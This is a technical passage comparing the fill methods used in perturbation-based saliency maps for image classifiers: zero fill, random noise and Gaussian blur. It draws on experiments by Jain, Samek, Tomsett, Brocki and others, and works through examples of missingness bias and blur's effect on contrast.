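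To measure the effect, they took 10,000 images from the ImageNet validation set and divided each into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. They removed patches step by step in three orders: random, most salient first and least salient first. They mainly compared ResNet-50, a convolutional network, with ViT-S, a vision transformer of similar size. They blacked out patches for ResNet-50 and dropped them from the input for ViT-S. Both networks were trained with the same basic augmentations, random crops and horizontal flips, so ViT-S had no special training on missing regions.

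The results for ResNet-50 were poor on all three of their measures:

- **Overall predictions.** With half of each image blacked out at random, predictions shifted from a roughly even spread over the classes to a few unrelated ones, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. ViT-S kept a roughly even spread.
- **Individual predictions.** ResNet-50 changed its answers rapidly even when the least salient patches went first. ViT-S kept most of its original answers with large parts of the image gone.
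- **Quality of the wrong answers.** Jain and colleagues measured how close each new label was to the old one in WordNet, a hierarchy of word meanings. By the time they had blacked out 25% of the image, ResNet-50's new labels were largely irrelevant to the picture. ViT-S tended to move to a related class, for instance from flatworm to sea slug.

Removing patches also removes real information, so some predictions should change. Jain and colleagues' retraining experiment suggests that this lost information isn't the main reason they do. They trained another ResNet-50 on images with half of the patches blacked out at random, and its predictions changed much less as they removed patches. The remaining pixels therefore contained enough evidence for a ResNet, but the ordinarily trained one didn't use it.

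Switching from black to grey doesn't solve the problem. The dataset's mean colour, a random colour for each image and a random colour for each pixel all gave nearly the same results as black. The bias also appeared in other convolutional networks and with irregular superpixels instead of squares. Patches of up to 56 by 56 pixels still caused it, though it was weaker for very large ones. ImageNet's puzzle classes probably aggravate the effect, but they can't be the whole cause, because ResNet-50's predictions also changed faster than ViT-S's on CIFAR-10, a set of small images whose ten classes are all animals or vehicles.

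These experiments are harsher than a basic occlusion map, where a single 32-by-32-pixel square hides only 2% of a 224-by-224-pixel image. LIME and RISE hide around half of the image in a typical run. RISE's soft edges should help, as Sakowicz argues, and he blurs his own masks for the same reason. But Jain and colleagues didn't test RISE, so the size of any benefit is unclear.

### Dropping patches in vision transformers

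A convolutional network slides its filters over a complete grid of pixels, so a hidden region still needs pixel values. A vision transformer first cuts the image into patches and converts each one into a token, a list of numbers that also encodes the patch's position. Its later layers use attention, which combines information across tokens and accepts any number of them. Jain and colleagues hide a region by deleting its tokens before these layers, so they don't need a fill colour. The remaining tokens keep their original positions.

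The architecture seems to account for much of the improvement. When Jain and colleagues blacked out patches, the bias was much smaller in ViT-S than in ResNet-50, and dropping the tokens instead reduced it further. Retraining ViT-S with missing patches barely changed its behaviour, which suggests that the original network could already handle them.

Dropping tokens requires access to the model's internals, so it loses one of the main advantages of perturbation methods. It also rules out soft masks like those in RISE and masks learned by gradient descent, because a token is either present or absent. The hidden region also has to follow the patch grid. For irregular superpixels, Jain and colleagues dropped every token that overlapped the region, which removed somewhat more than they intended.

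### Consequences for LIME

If blanking almost any set of patches makes the prediction collapse, LIME's runs with random regions hidden contain little information about which patches mattered.

Jain and colleagues tested how much the fill colour changes LIME explanations by using eight colours, one for every combination of red, green and blue at either 0 or full strength. They used 1,000 masked versions of each image and compared the top-ranked patches for all 28 pairs of colours. For ResNet-50, the agreement between two colours was almost as low as between random explanations. Two random choices of 20 patches out of 196, for example, share about two on average. The colours included bright magenta and yellow, which few people would use, so the disagreement between black and mean grey could be smaller. ViT-S with dropped tokens agreed perfectly because it doesn't use the fill colour, so the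 agreement doesn't show that its explanations are correct.

Jain and colleagues also compared four explanations for each network: its own LIME explanation, one from the same architecture trained with a different random seed, one from the other architecture, and a random one. They removed the top-ranked patches of each and counted how often the prediction changed. On ResNet-50, all four changed predictions at roughly the same rate. Masks learned with a version of Fong and Vedaldi's method, using a black fill, also did no better than random. On ViT-S, the network's own explanation changed predictions most often, followed by the one from the same architecture with a different seed.

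The ResNet-50 result doesn't prove that its LIME explanations were worthless, because the test itself blacks out patches and the bias could hide a real difference in quality. The low agreement between colours is more direct evidence against LIME. After the network was retrained with missing patches, the test did separate the four explanations, and the retrained ResNet's own explanation came out best. But retraining produces a different network, whose explanations may not apply to the original.

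### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Later work still finds missingness bias. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) shows partly masked photographs that ResNet-50 misclassifies but vision transformers classify correctly after discarding the masked tokens. The wrong labels are plausible, unlike the crossword labels reported in 2022. These examples don't show how often such errors occur. The paper's claim that discarding tokens causes no bias at all goes further than the large reduction Jain and colleagues found.

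*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) reports the problem in tumour classification. Models misclassified masked images even when the masks left the central patches uncovered, where the tumour was most likely to be. A saliency method run on such a model could assign importance to tissue at the edge of the image merely because covering it disrupted the prediction.

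Masking doesn't always have such drastic effects. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) examines regions that ResNets and vision transformers use as shortcuts, meaning cues that correlate with the right answer without being part of the task. Masking the 32 regions with the highest shortcut contributions, 12.5% of the image, often preserved or improved accuracy. Masking the same number of task-relevant regions did the most damage, so the location of the masks mattered. The paper still cautions that masking can move images away from the training distribution.

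Most of this evidence comes from ResNets and standard vision transformers. It is less clear how strongly the large multimodal models now in wide use react to blanked patches. Many of them process images as patches, which may make them less sensitive, but Jain and colleagues' results for one small transformer are weak evidence of how these larger models behave.

### Reasons to use zero fill anyway

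Zero fill always produces the same input from the same image and mask, so an occlusion map needs no averaging over random fills, and two people who use the same fill colour should get the same result. It takes one multiplication per pixel, with no filter width to choose and no second model to run. Because the constant is the same for every image, developers can also include it in training, as Jain and colleagues did.

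The most important advantage of zero fill is that it erases a region's own pixels completely. The network can infer the missing content from the surroundings, but not from traces left inside the region. The exception is when the mask follows an object's outline, as superpixels often do. The patch then becomes a silhouette, and a grey silhouette of a bird may still look like a bird. Square patches mostly avoid this.

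Zero fill erases a region completely, so a small drop in the score is more informative than it would be under blur. If the region differs clearly from the fill and the score hardly changes, the network can probably produce its answer without those pixels. Under blur, the network could instead be using information that the filter left behind. A large drop under zero fill is harder to interpret, because the filled patch may have caused it. Covering an irrelevant area of the same size and shape gives a rough estimate of the patch's own effect. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* includes a similar control with randomly chosen regions.

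## Random noise in Samek and colleagues' region-removal test (2015)

Random noise erases a region's pixels as completely as zero fill does, but doesn't replace them with one flat colour. In *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) compared two kinds of noise with a constant fill and a light blur, and found that noise lowered a network's score much more. They used uniform noise for their main experiments. The comparison is good evidence that noise removes information, but it doesn't show how much of the drop in score comes from the noise itself.

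### The test

Samek and colleagues wanted to judge heat maps made by other methods. Their test takes a finished map and checks whether the regions it ranks highest really matter:

1. Divide the image into non-overlapping regions of 9 by 9 pixels and rank them by their values in the heat map.
2. Replace every pixel in the top region with a random colour and record the network's score for the class it originally predicted.
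3. Leave that region altered, replace the next one, and continue until 100 regions are gone.

Each region covers 0.157% of the image, so the full test alters 15.7% of it. Samek and colleagues call this order "most relevant first", or MoRF. As in the deletion test for RISE, a good map should make the score fall quickly. They measure this with the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC):

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\left\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)}) \right\rangle$$

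Here $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ replacements, $L$ is the number of replacements, and the angle brackets mean an average over all test images. If a score starts at 10 and falls to 7, 5 and 4 over three steps, the drops from the starting score are 0, 3, 5 and 6, and the AOPC is their average, 3.5.

Samek and colleagues ran the test on 5,040 images from each of three datasets, using two convolutional networks with a design from 2012. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which they had helped to develop, passes the score backwards through the network and divides it among the pixels. LRP had the highest AOPC on all three datasets. On SUN397, a collection of scene photographs, gradient-based maps did worse than a random ordering of the regions.

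In the 2017 journal version of the paper, *Evaluating the Visualization of What a DNN Has Learned*, Samek et al. explained that a region 9 pixels wide roughly matches the size of the networks' filters. They also repeated the test with regions 1 to 19 pixels wide. LRP still performed best, but another method, deconvolution, beat the gradient maps only with the 9- and 19-pixel regions. Their explanation is that noise covering a whole filter disrupts its response, while noise in a single pixel barely changes it. The size of the noisy region can therefore affect which heat map looks better.

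### Four ways to fill a region

An appendix to the 2015 paper compares four replacements:

- Uniform noise draws each pixel's red, green and blue values from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. Each value has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of $0.5\sqrt{1/3}$, or about 0.29.
- Dirichlet noise draws each pixel's colour from a distribution meant to match the colours in real images.
- The constant fill gives each pixel the average colour of all images at that position. It varies across the image, because the top of a photograph is often bright sky.
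- The blur uses a Gaussian filter with a $\sigma$ of 3 pixels.

Samek and colleagues included Dirichlet noise because uniform noise averages 0.5, while the mean value over their images was above 0.55 at some positions. A beta distribution can fit the values of a single colour channel, and the Dirichlet distribution is its usual extension to several channels. But the components of a Dirichlet draw must add up to 1, while red, green and blue can add up to anything from 0 to 3, so Samek and colleagues used a modified version with a fourth component.

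This matches the colours of individual pixels but not the similarity between neighbouring pixels in photographs, so Dirichlet noise is still speckled. *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods* (2022) describes a related option, sampling the replacement pixels from other training images. Copying a whole patch from one image would keep neighbouring pixels similar, but the patch might contain part of another object.

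According to Samek and colleagues, an ideal replacement removes information without introducing spurious structure. It also preserves the statistics of the image and keeps it close to the data manifold, the set of images that resemble the training data. To compare the four fills, they ran the test a second time in reverse order, least relevant first (LeRF). A good replacement should destroy the score when it covers relevant regions and leave it alone when it covers irrelevant ones. They measure the gap with the area between the two perturbation curves (ABPC):

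$$\text{ABPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\left\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} f(x^{(k)}_{\text{LeRF}}) - f(x^{(k)}_{\text{MoRF}}) \right\rangle$$

Samek and colleagues ran this comparison on SUN397 with LRP heat maps, using the score from the network's last linear layer, before conversion to a probability. They published the results as curves, without ABPC values. With blur, the score stayed relatively flat even as the most relevant regions were removed. The constant fill didn't produce an abrupt drop either. Both kinds of noise lowered the score much more and had significantly larger ABPCs.

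### How much the comparison shows

A larger ABPC doesn't mean that a fill has fewer artifacts. Samek and colleagues note that noise made the score fall faster in both orders, so it also did more damage in the regions that LRP ranked as least relevant. Noise still had the larger gap because its effect on relevant regions was greater. The following invented scores show how a fill can win in this way:

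| Fill | Most relevant first | Least relevant first | ABPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 10, 7, 5, 4 | 10, 9, 8, 7 | 2.0 |
| Constant | 10, 9, 8, 7 | 10, 9.8, 9.6, 9.4 | 1.2 |

Noise has the better ABPC in this example. But covering the irrelevant regions with noise lowers the classifier's score by 3 points, half as much as covering the relevant ones. The constant lowers it by only 0.6 points in the irrelevant regions, a fifth as much as in the relevant ones, so someone worried about artifacts might reasonably prefer the constant.

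The faster drop in the reverse order may not be entirely an artifact. SUN397 contains cluttered scenes, and Samek and colleagues point out that such scenes have evidence almost everywhere, so even the lowest-ranked regions may have helped the network. LRP could also have ranked some regions wrongly. Images with backgrounds known to be irrelevant would make it easier to tell these explanations apart.

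The blur was also weak. *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison* calls a $\sigma$ of 3 pixels arguably small, and Fong and Vedaldi later used up to 10. The appendix therefore shows that noise removes more than a light blur does, but it gives little evidence about a heavy one.

### Why they chose uniform noise

Samek and colleagues chose random noise mainly because of how they define relevance. They count a region as highly relevant if replacing its content in arbitrary ways lowers the score, and they didn't want the result to depend on one specialised way of removing it. If the score drops only when a region is turned black, for instance, the region doesn't meet this definition.

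In the journal version, Samek et al. add that uniform noise is "model-free". A fill that estimates plausible content needs a model of images, and that model's assumptions could bias the test. They also say that uniform noise treats all regions equally and tests the classifier on inputs off the data manifold. This last point is hard to reconcile with the 2015 appendix, which lists staying near the manifold as a property of an ideal replacement. The journal version omits the comparison of the four fills.

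The case for noise doesn't depend on resolving this. Noise shares zero fill's main advantages, but it doesn't use a single fill colour, which would make content of that colour invisible in every run.

### The contrast that noise adds

Two values drawn independently from a uniform distribution differ on average by a third of the range, or 85 levels on the 0-to-255 scale. Neighbouring pixels in a clear sky usually differ by only a few levels. A noisy patch therefore contains strong fine-grained contrast that is rare in photographs, and filters that detect edges or texture may respond to it.

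The stripe detector from the four-pixel example shows why averaging over many draws may not remove this effect. Its response is 0 for flat sky and averages 0 for uniform noise, with a standard deviation of 0.14. The networks in Samek and colleagues' test have rectified units, which set negative responses to 0 and leave positive ones unchanged. After this step, the average response to noise is about 0.06, which is 12% of the detector's response to perfect black and white stripes. More draws make the estimate of this average more precise without moving it closer to 0.

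Later layers could treat this false texture as evidence for or against the class, so noise can make a region look less or more important than it is. Samek and colleagues mention that other researchers had constructed noise-like, rainbow-coloured images that networks classified with high confidence. Those researchers had searched for such images, and a random patch is much less likely to have so strong an effect. But a network's response to noise isn't always neutral. In 2022 tests, Jain and colleagues found nearly the same missingness bias with random pixel colours as with black. In learned masks, noise also gives the optimiser extra contrasts that it can use.

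Large filters, by contrast, respond to the average of many pixels. The mean of 81 uniform random values is 0.5 with a standard deviation of only 0.03, so a filter that averages over the whole region responds to a noisy patch almost as it does to a mid-grey one. As in the four-pixel example, mid-grey content causes no average drop in a linear model's output.

In a real network, covering a grey elephant with noise would probably still change the output, because smooth skin and noise activate different small filters. But a drop in the output would be hard to interpret, since the network may have relied on the smooth skin or may only have reacted to the noise.

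### Variation between draws

Two people who run the same test with fresh noise will get different results. For a score equal to the mean of $k$ pixels, averaged over $n$ independent draws, the standard deviation is

$$\frac{0.289}{\sqrt{k\,n}}$$

With four pixels and one draw, the error is 0.14, as in the earlier example. Ten draws reduce it to 0.046 and 100 draws to 0.014, so halving the error takes four times as many runs. The occlusion map with 625 positions would need 6,250 runs with ten draws per position, or 62,500 with 100.

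Small differences between regions take especially many draws to detect. Suppose the true average drops for two four-pixel regions are 0.30 and 0.35. With one draw each, the difference between the estimates has a standard deviation of 0.20, four times the true difference. Reducing it to 0.025, half the true difference, takes about 67 draws per region.

Four pixels are an extreme case. The mean of a 32-by-32-pixel square has a standard deviation of only 0.009 across draws, so one or two draws might be enough for a network that responded only to average brightness. But networks also respond to small patterns, and the noise under any one filter is no less variable in a larger patch. The practical way to find out how many draws a map needs is to recompute it with new draws and see how much it changes.

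Samek and colleagues repeated their process ten times. With 100 steps and 5,040 images, this took about 5 million network runs for each heat-map method on each dataset, and they give running time as a reason for not using more images. A method such as RISE already averages thousands of runs, so it could draw new noise for each mask without extra runs, although its maps might need more masks to become stable.

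### Replacing pixels and adding noise to them

"Adding noise" can also mean adding a random number to the original value instead of replacing it, $x' = x + \varepsilon$. This leaves much of the region readable.

Take a 9-by-9 region that is bright on the left, with a value of 0.8, and dark on the right, with 0.2. If uniform noise replaces the pixels, the four leftmost columns and the four rightmost columns both average about 0.5, give or take 0.05, and the contrast is gone. If Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 is added instead, the left still averages about 0.8 and the right about 0.2, again give or take 0.05. Individual pixels look heavily corrupted, but any filter that averages over a few dozen of them can still detect the edge. (Clipping the values to the range from 0 to 1 weakens the contrast somewhat without removing it.)

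In the linear model, replacement lowers the score by the sum of $w(x-a)$, which depends on the region's content. Added noise instead changes the score by the sum of $w\varepsilon$, which doesn't depend on $x$. If $\varepsilon$ has a mean of 0, the average drop is 0 for every region, even one that determines the whole score. Added noise can show how sensitive a network is to disturbances, but it is a poor way to measure how much the network relies on a region's original content.

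Where a soft mask is 0.5, the blending formula keeps half of the original contrast and adds noise. The faded border of a noisy region therefore still contains some of the original information, even though its centre contains none.

### Tomsett and colleagues' comparison with the dataset mean

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) tested whether the choice of fill changes which saliency method scores best. They used the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 and a small convolutional network that was 86% accurate. They replaced up to 100 single pixels, about 10% of each 32-by-32-pixel image, with either the dataset mean or uniform random colours. They compared maps from four saliency methods and from an edge detector, which ignores the network.

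When the most relevant pixels were removed first, gradient times input ranked highest with the mean fill, while SHAP ranked highest with noise. For a given method, the scores of individual images were only partly consistent between the two fills, with rank correlations between 0.57 and 0.77.

Tomsett and colleagues also measured whether the methods kept the same order from image to image. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if every image gives the same ranking and 0 if the rankings agree no better than chance. After 100 replacements the values were:

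| Removal order | Maps compared | Dataset mean | Uniform noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most relevant first | All five | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| Most relevant first | Without edge detector | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Least relevant first | All five | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Least relevant first | Without edge detector | 0.23 | 0.28 |

All of these are well below 0.65, the level below which researchers often consider such agreement unreliable. Tomsett and colleagues suggest that the random colours may explain why noise did worse in the first order. They found its slightly better results in the reverse order hard to explain. Perhaps mean-coloured pixels in unimportant areas hardly change the score, which leaves the methods nearly tied and their ranking close to arbitrary.

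The one clear advantage of noise was that random colours break up edges. Replacing the pixels along an edge with the mean colour changes the edge's contrast but doesn't remove it. When the most relevant pixels were removed first, the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition, whose maps resemble edge maps, both scored better under noise. The same effect may help explain Samek and colleagues' result, since they observe that the pixels that LRP marks often trace an object's shape.

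*Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison* objects that Tomsett and colleagues' random image changes with every run, which harms consistency and reproducibility and could have affected their findings. The objection applies mainly to the alpha values, which depend on rankings for individual images, where one unlucky draw can reverse the order of two methods. It is less convincing against the change of winner, because that result rests on averages over 10,000 images with very narrow confidence intervals, so differences between draws should largely cancel out.

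Tomsett and colleagues tested only one small network, and they caution against generalising from it. But *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) also found that the fill matters. Switching the evaluator's fill from blur to the channel mean changed the ranking of the saliency methods, and a check on matched images suggested that the fill was the cause. That comparison didn't include noise.

Fixing the random seed would make the results reproducible. If every method receives the same noise at the same pixels, differences between methods no longer come from one getting more favorable noise. But the results still depend on that particular noise image, so a fixed seed doesn't replace averaging over several draws.

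## How much information Gaussian blur leaves in a region

A Gaussian blur weakens fine patterns much more than coarse ones, so how much of a region survives depends on the size of its patterns. At the 10-pixel blur width that Fong and Vedaldi used, stripes that repeat every 16 pixels vanish, while stripes that repeat every 64 pixels keep 62% of their contrast. A model that relies on large shapes or colour may therefore still be able to use a region after the blur, in which case the saliency map gives that region too low a score.

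### What the filter keeps

Take stripes whose brightness follows a cosine wave that repeats every $P$ pixels. Because the filter is symmetric, blurring them produces another cosine wave with the same period, the same average brightness and the light and dark bands in the same places. Only the contrast changes. The fraction that remains is the weighted average of the cosine under the filter:

$$\int g_\sigma(v)\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi v}{P}\right)dv = e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2/P^2}$$

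Rounded to whole percentages, this gives:

| Stripes repeat every | $\sigma = 3$ | $\sigma = 5$ | $\sigma = 10$ | $\sigma = 14$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 pixels | 6% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 16 pixels | 50% | 15% | 0% | 0% |
| 32 pixels | 84% | 62% | 15% | 2% |
| 64 pixels | 96% | 89% | 62% | 39% |
| 128 pixels | 99% | 97% | 89% | 79% |

The contrast that remains after blurring depends only on the ratio of $\sigma$ to $P$. Stripes lose half their contrast when they repeat every $5.3\sigma$ pixels, and nearly all of it when they repeat every $2\sigma$ pixels. Each repeat contains a light band and a dark one, so a single band 32 pixels wide corresponds to the 64-pixel row.

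The formula also applies to photographs, because any image is a sum of such waves and the filter acts on each separately. A sharp edge contains fine and coarse waves. The blur removes the fine ones and turns the edge into a gradual ramp, but the two sides still differ.

Whether a model can still detect a blurred pattern also depends on how strong the pattern was before blurring. If 15% of the contrast remains, black and white stripes still differ by about 37 levels out of 255, but faint stripes that started 20 levels apart end up 3 levels apart. Xu and colleagues make the same point about their blur-based method, in which features with less variation in brightness disappear at smaller blur widths.

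The effect of a given $\sigma$ also depends on the size of the image. A $\sigma$ of 10 pixels is 4.5% of the width of a 224-pixel image, but only 1% of the width of a 1,000-pixel one. Blurring the larger image equally would require a $\sigma$ of about 45 pixels.

### How much of a region's colour survives

Suppose a square of one colour lies on a background of another. After blurring, each pixel in the square is a mixture of the two colours. Averaged over a square of width $w$, the share that comes from the square itself is

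$$\left[\operatorname{erf}\!\left(\frac{w}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)-\frac{\sigma}{w}\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\left(1-e^{-w^2/2\sigma^2}\right)\right]^2$$

where erf is the error function, which gives the part of a bell curve that lies within a certain distance of its centre.

| Width of the square | $\sigma = 3$ | $\sigma = 10$ | $\sigma = 14$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 pixels | 72% | 28% | 17% |
| 32 pixels | 86% | 56% | 43% |
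| 64 pixels | 93% | 77% | 68% |
| 128 pixels | 96% | 88% | 83% |

Most of the loss is near the edges. With a $\sigma$ of 10, the centre of the 64-pixel square keeps 99.7% of its own colour. A red bus that fills half of a 224-pixel photograph is still a large red object after this blur.

### Why important regions get low scores

It helps to divide a region's content into a coarse part $c$, which survives the blur, and fine detail $d$, which doesn't. If $f$ is the model's score and $a$ is a replacement without any of the region's information, then

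$$\underbrace{f(c+d)-f(a)}_{\text{full drop}} = \underbrace{f(c+d)-f(c)}_{\text{drop under blur}} + \underbrace{f(c)-f(a)}_{\text{missed by blur}}$$

The drop in score under blur leaves out the part of the score that the region's coarse content can support by itself. If the model uses only coarse content, the drop is zero, even if the region determines the entire score.

The error can be larger than you would estimate from the contrast table, because classifiers usually report probabilities, which level off near 1. Suppose a model computes $z = 10r - 3$, where $r$ is the fraction of a shape's contrast that remains, and converts it to a probability with the logistic function $1/(1+e^{-z})$. The probability is 0.999 for the intact image, 0.961 with 62% of the contrast left, and 0.047 with none left. Removing all the contrast therefore lowers the probability by 0.95, but a blur that removes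 38% of it lowers the probability by only 0.04.

Blur-based saliency maps most underestimate the importance of colours, the outlines of large objects and smooth backgrounds such as sky, water and snow. Lettering, eyes, fur and other fine details are less affected because the blur removes them more thoroughly. In a map of a fire engine, for example, the lettering on the side could outrank the red bodywork even if the network relies mainly on the red.

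How much information blur leaves can depend as much on the size of the region as on $\sigma$. Suppose a model's score depends equally on two coloured squares, 16 and 128 pixels wide, and responds in proportion to how far each differs from the background. With a $\sigma$ of 10, blurring removes 72% of the small square's contribution and 12% of the large one's. The map therefore gives the small square six times the score of the large one, although they are equally important.

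Blurring only part of a large object doesn't help remove information about it, because blur has no effect far from the edges of an evenly coloured area. Blurring the whole object at least mixes some background into its edges.

Blur may even hide a model's reliance on fine texture, if the model can use shape instead. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) tested models on images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. Among the times a model chose either the shape's class or the texture's class, they measured the share in which it chose the shape's. For OpenCLIP ViT-H-14, a vision transformer from 2022, this share rose from 0.60 on the original images to 0.96 after a blur with a $\sigma$ of 2.5 pixels.

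In an ordinary photograph, shape and texture usually indicate the same class. A model that was using a cat's fur might use the cat's outline after the blur and give nearly the same probability. The small drop would show that the model doesn't need the texture, but not that it ignored the texture in the original photograph. Wolff and colleagues blurred whole images, so it is unclear how often blurring a single region causes such a switch.

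### Widening the filter or pasting in a blurred copy

Widening the filter pixel by pixel, as Fong and Vedaldi did in 2017, and pasting in a copy blurred once, as Brunke, Agrawal and George do in *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison*, give different results only where the mask is partly on. For a wide area where the mask is 0.5 and the maximum $\sigma$ is 10, stripes keep the following share of their contrast:

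| Stripes repeat every | Filter widened to $\sigma = 5$ | Half original, half blurred copy |
|---|---|---|
| 16 pixels | 15% | 50% |
| 32 pixels | 62% | 57% |
| 64 pixels | 89% | 81% |

Pasting leaves a faint but sharp version of the original in these areas, so even small text may still be legible. Widening removes the fine detail but leaves slightly more of the coarse structure. The difference hardly matters for masks with a narrow soft border, but it matters much more for RISE's masks, which fade gradually across most of the image.

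In a pasted copy, content from outside the region also bleeds in. A pixel just inside a straight edge takes half its colour from outside the region. With a $\sigma$ of 10, this share falls to 16% at 10 pixels from the edge and 2% at 20 pixels. Widening the filter instead has the same effect wherever the filter reaches its full width, but pixels along a soft border use narrower filters, which take in less from outside.

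This bleeding can distort the map in two ways. If the tested square covers a patch of lawn next to a brown dog, the blur spreads some brown into the lawn, so a change in the score may come from the dog's colour rather than the loss of the grass. If the square covers half of the dog's face, the other half bleeds into it and restores some of the evidence the blur was supposed to remove. Cutting the region out before blurring would prevent both problems, but the fill would then keep all of the region's average colour.

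### Which blur widths remove the class

Two of the blur widths used in earlier work were too small. In 2021, Brunke, Agrawal and George tested ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs and found that the target class can keep a probability much greater than 0 even when the whole image is blurred with a $\sigma$ of 3, which Samek and colleagues used, or 5, which Petsiuk and colleagues used. With a $\sigma$ of 10, the probability was approximately 0. They describe these probabilities only in words.

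This probably isn't because a $\sigma$ of 10 erases all structure, since the contrast table shows that patterns that repeat every 64 pixels keep 62% of their contrast. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, many of them very similar, so a network often needs fine detail to pick the right one.

In 2020, Xu and colleagues gradually sharpened blurred photographs and tracked the evidence for each class in the Inception-ResNet-v2 network. Most of the evidence for "steel arch bridge" appeared as $\sigma$ fell from 6 to 3, and most of the evidence for "Maltese dog" only as it fell from 3 to 0. The dogs filled about as much of the frame as the bridges, so object size doesn't explain the difference. A fill with a $\sigma$ of 3 would probably remove much of what identifies the dog's breed while leaving the bridge recognisable.

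Brocki and Chung (2022), in *Evaluation of Interpretability Methods and Perturbation Artifacts in Neural Networks*, chose a wider blur than Brunke, Agrawal and George did for the same network and dataset. They blurred whole ImageNet images by increasing amounts and plotted ResNet-50's accuracy. They required at minimum that accuracy be very close to zero when the substrate replaces the entire image. They chose a $\sigma$ of 14, which they call conservative. This blur turns a photograph into a smooth colour gradient in which a person can't make out the object.

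### What a fully blurred image can show

Checking the class probability of a fully blurred image can rule out a blur that is too weak. If the probability stays high and a plain grey image doesn't also score high, the blur has left usable evidence. The grey image is needed because a model may favour some classes whatever the input.

A probability near zero is less informative, because in a saliency test the rest of the image stays sharp and the model can combine it with what remains in the blurred region. Suppose a model adds up evidence for "dog", subtracts 6 and applies the logistic function. The dog's body supplies 5, and the rest of the photograph, including a lead and a collar, also supplies 5. Blurring reduces the body's contribution to 2 and the rest's to 0.

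| Image | Evidence minus 6 | Probability of "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 4 | 0.98 |
| Everything blurred | −4 | 0.02 |
| Only the body blurred | 1 | 0.73 |
| Body's information fully removed | −1 | 0.27 |

Blurring the whole image lowers the probability to 0.02, so the blur passes the whole-image check. But the saliency map made with this blur gives the body a value of 0.25, when the correct value is 0.71.

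Even when the probability for one class is low, a blurred region can still contain useful information. A blurred Maltese may get a probability near zero because the model now assigns a higher probability to another white breed. The blur has removed the details of the breed but not the evidence for a small white dog, and that evidence matters if the user wants to know why the model distinguishes dogs from cats. The probability could also be low because the model handles blurred images poorly in general, which would be a perturbation artifact.

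Brocki and Chung chose their $\sigma$ using average accuracy, which also hides differences between images. Average accuracy can be near zero even if a large, distinctive shape remains recognisable in a few photographs. Anyone explaining a single prediction should check the blurred version of that image.

Tokas and colleagues check the altered region in its real surroundings. They compute a vision-language model's numerical representations of the image before and after the fill, then measure how closely the direction of the difference matches the concept they want to hide. This avoids some of the problems of blurring everything, but it doesn't measure how much of the concept is gone. Their formula divides the difference by its length, so a fill that only weakens a smile can score as well as one that removes it. The check also uses a different model from the one under study, and the two may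 not respond to the same remnants.

### Separating lost information from artifacts

Brocki and Chung mainly wanted to find out how much of the drop in accuracy comes from artifacts. They compared three substrates on ResNet-50: blur with a $\sigma$ of 14, uniform noise, and the average pixel value of each image. They replaced individual pixels in the order given by a saliency map, starting with either the most or the least important. Noise lowered accuracy fastest in both orders, and blur lowered it more gradually.

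They then estimated an upper limit for the artifacts under blur:

1. They measured $F$, the accumulated loss of accuracy when the most important pixels go first, and $U$, the same quantity when the least important go first. Each is an area above an accuracy curve.
2. They treated each loss as the sum of an information part and an artifact part. If losing information never raises accuracy, the artifact part of $U$ can't be larger than $U$ itself.
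3. The artifacts might be stronger in the other order, because important pixels form different patterns from unimportant ones. To test this, they applied masks to the wrong photographs, after shifting them by 10 to 100 pixels in each direction. Such a mask has nothing to do with the objects in the new photograph, so it should remove about the same amount of information in either order.
4. They attributed any remaining difference between the orders to the patterns, and added it to $U$ if it was positive. The result, $\delta$, is their upper limit for the artifacts in $F$.

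They tested four kinds of map. Vanilla gradient uses the gradient of the class score directly. Integrated gradients averages gradients along a path from a black image to the real one. SmoothGrad averages them over noisy copies of the image, and squared SmoothGrad squares them before averaging. The values below are areas multiplied by 100:

| Map | $F$, 20% of pixels | $\delta$, 20% | $F$, 40% of pixels | $\delta$, 40% |
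|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla gradient | 3.8 | 0.4 | 12.6 | 1.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 4.8 | 0.3 | 14.8 | 1.6 |
| SmoothGrad | 6.0 | 0.2 | 17.3 | 1.0 |
| Squared SmoothGrad | 5.7 | 0.2 | 16.8 | 1.0 |
| Random ranking | 2.1 | 0.8 | 8.1 | 3.0 |

Dividing an area by the fraction of pixels gives the average loss of accuracy over that range. For SmoothGrad, the average loss is about 30 percentage points over the first 20% of pixels, and artifacts account for at most 1 of those points. For the random ranking, the loss is about 10 points, and artifacts could account for 4. Brocki and Chung conclude that artifacts under blur are small enough that the maps can still be ranked meaningfully.

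A second test used no fill. It cropped the image to the smallest rectangle that contained the top 20% of a map's pixels (ignoring a few outliers), enlarged the crop and ran the network on it. A map scored better if its rectangle was small and kept a high class score. Squared SmoothGrad came first this time and SmoothGrad second, but the other methods ranked in the same order as before.

This is fairly good evidence that a wide blur causes modest artifacts when it replaces scattered pixels, but not that it removes enough information. Brocki and Chung chose blur over the other two substrates partly because it had the smallest $U$, and a substrate can have a small $U$ because it leaves the image almost unchanged. The least important pixels are often in the background, where blur may change little. If the network uses the colour of that background, blurring it won't reveal the effect, and $U$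 will still be small. Their estimate of the information part of $F$, between $F-\delta$ and $F$, also covers only the information that the blur removed.

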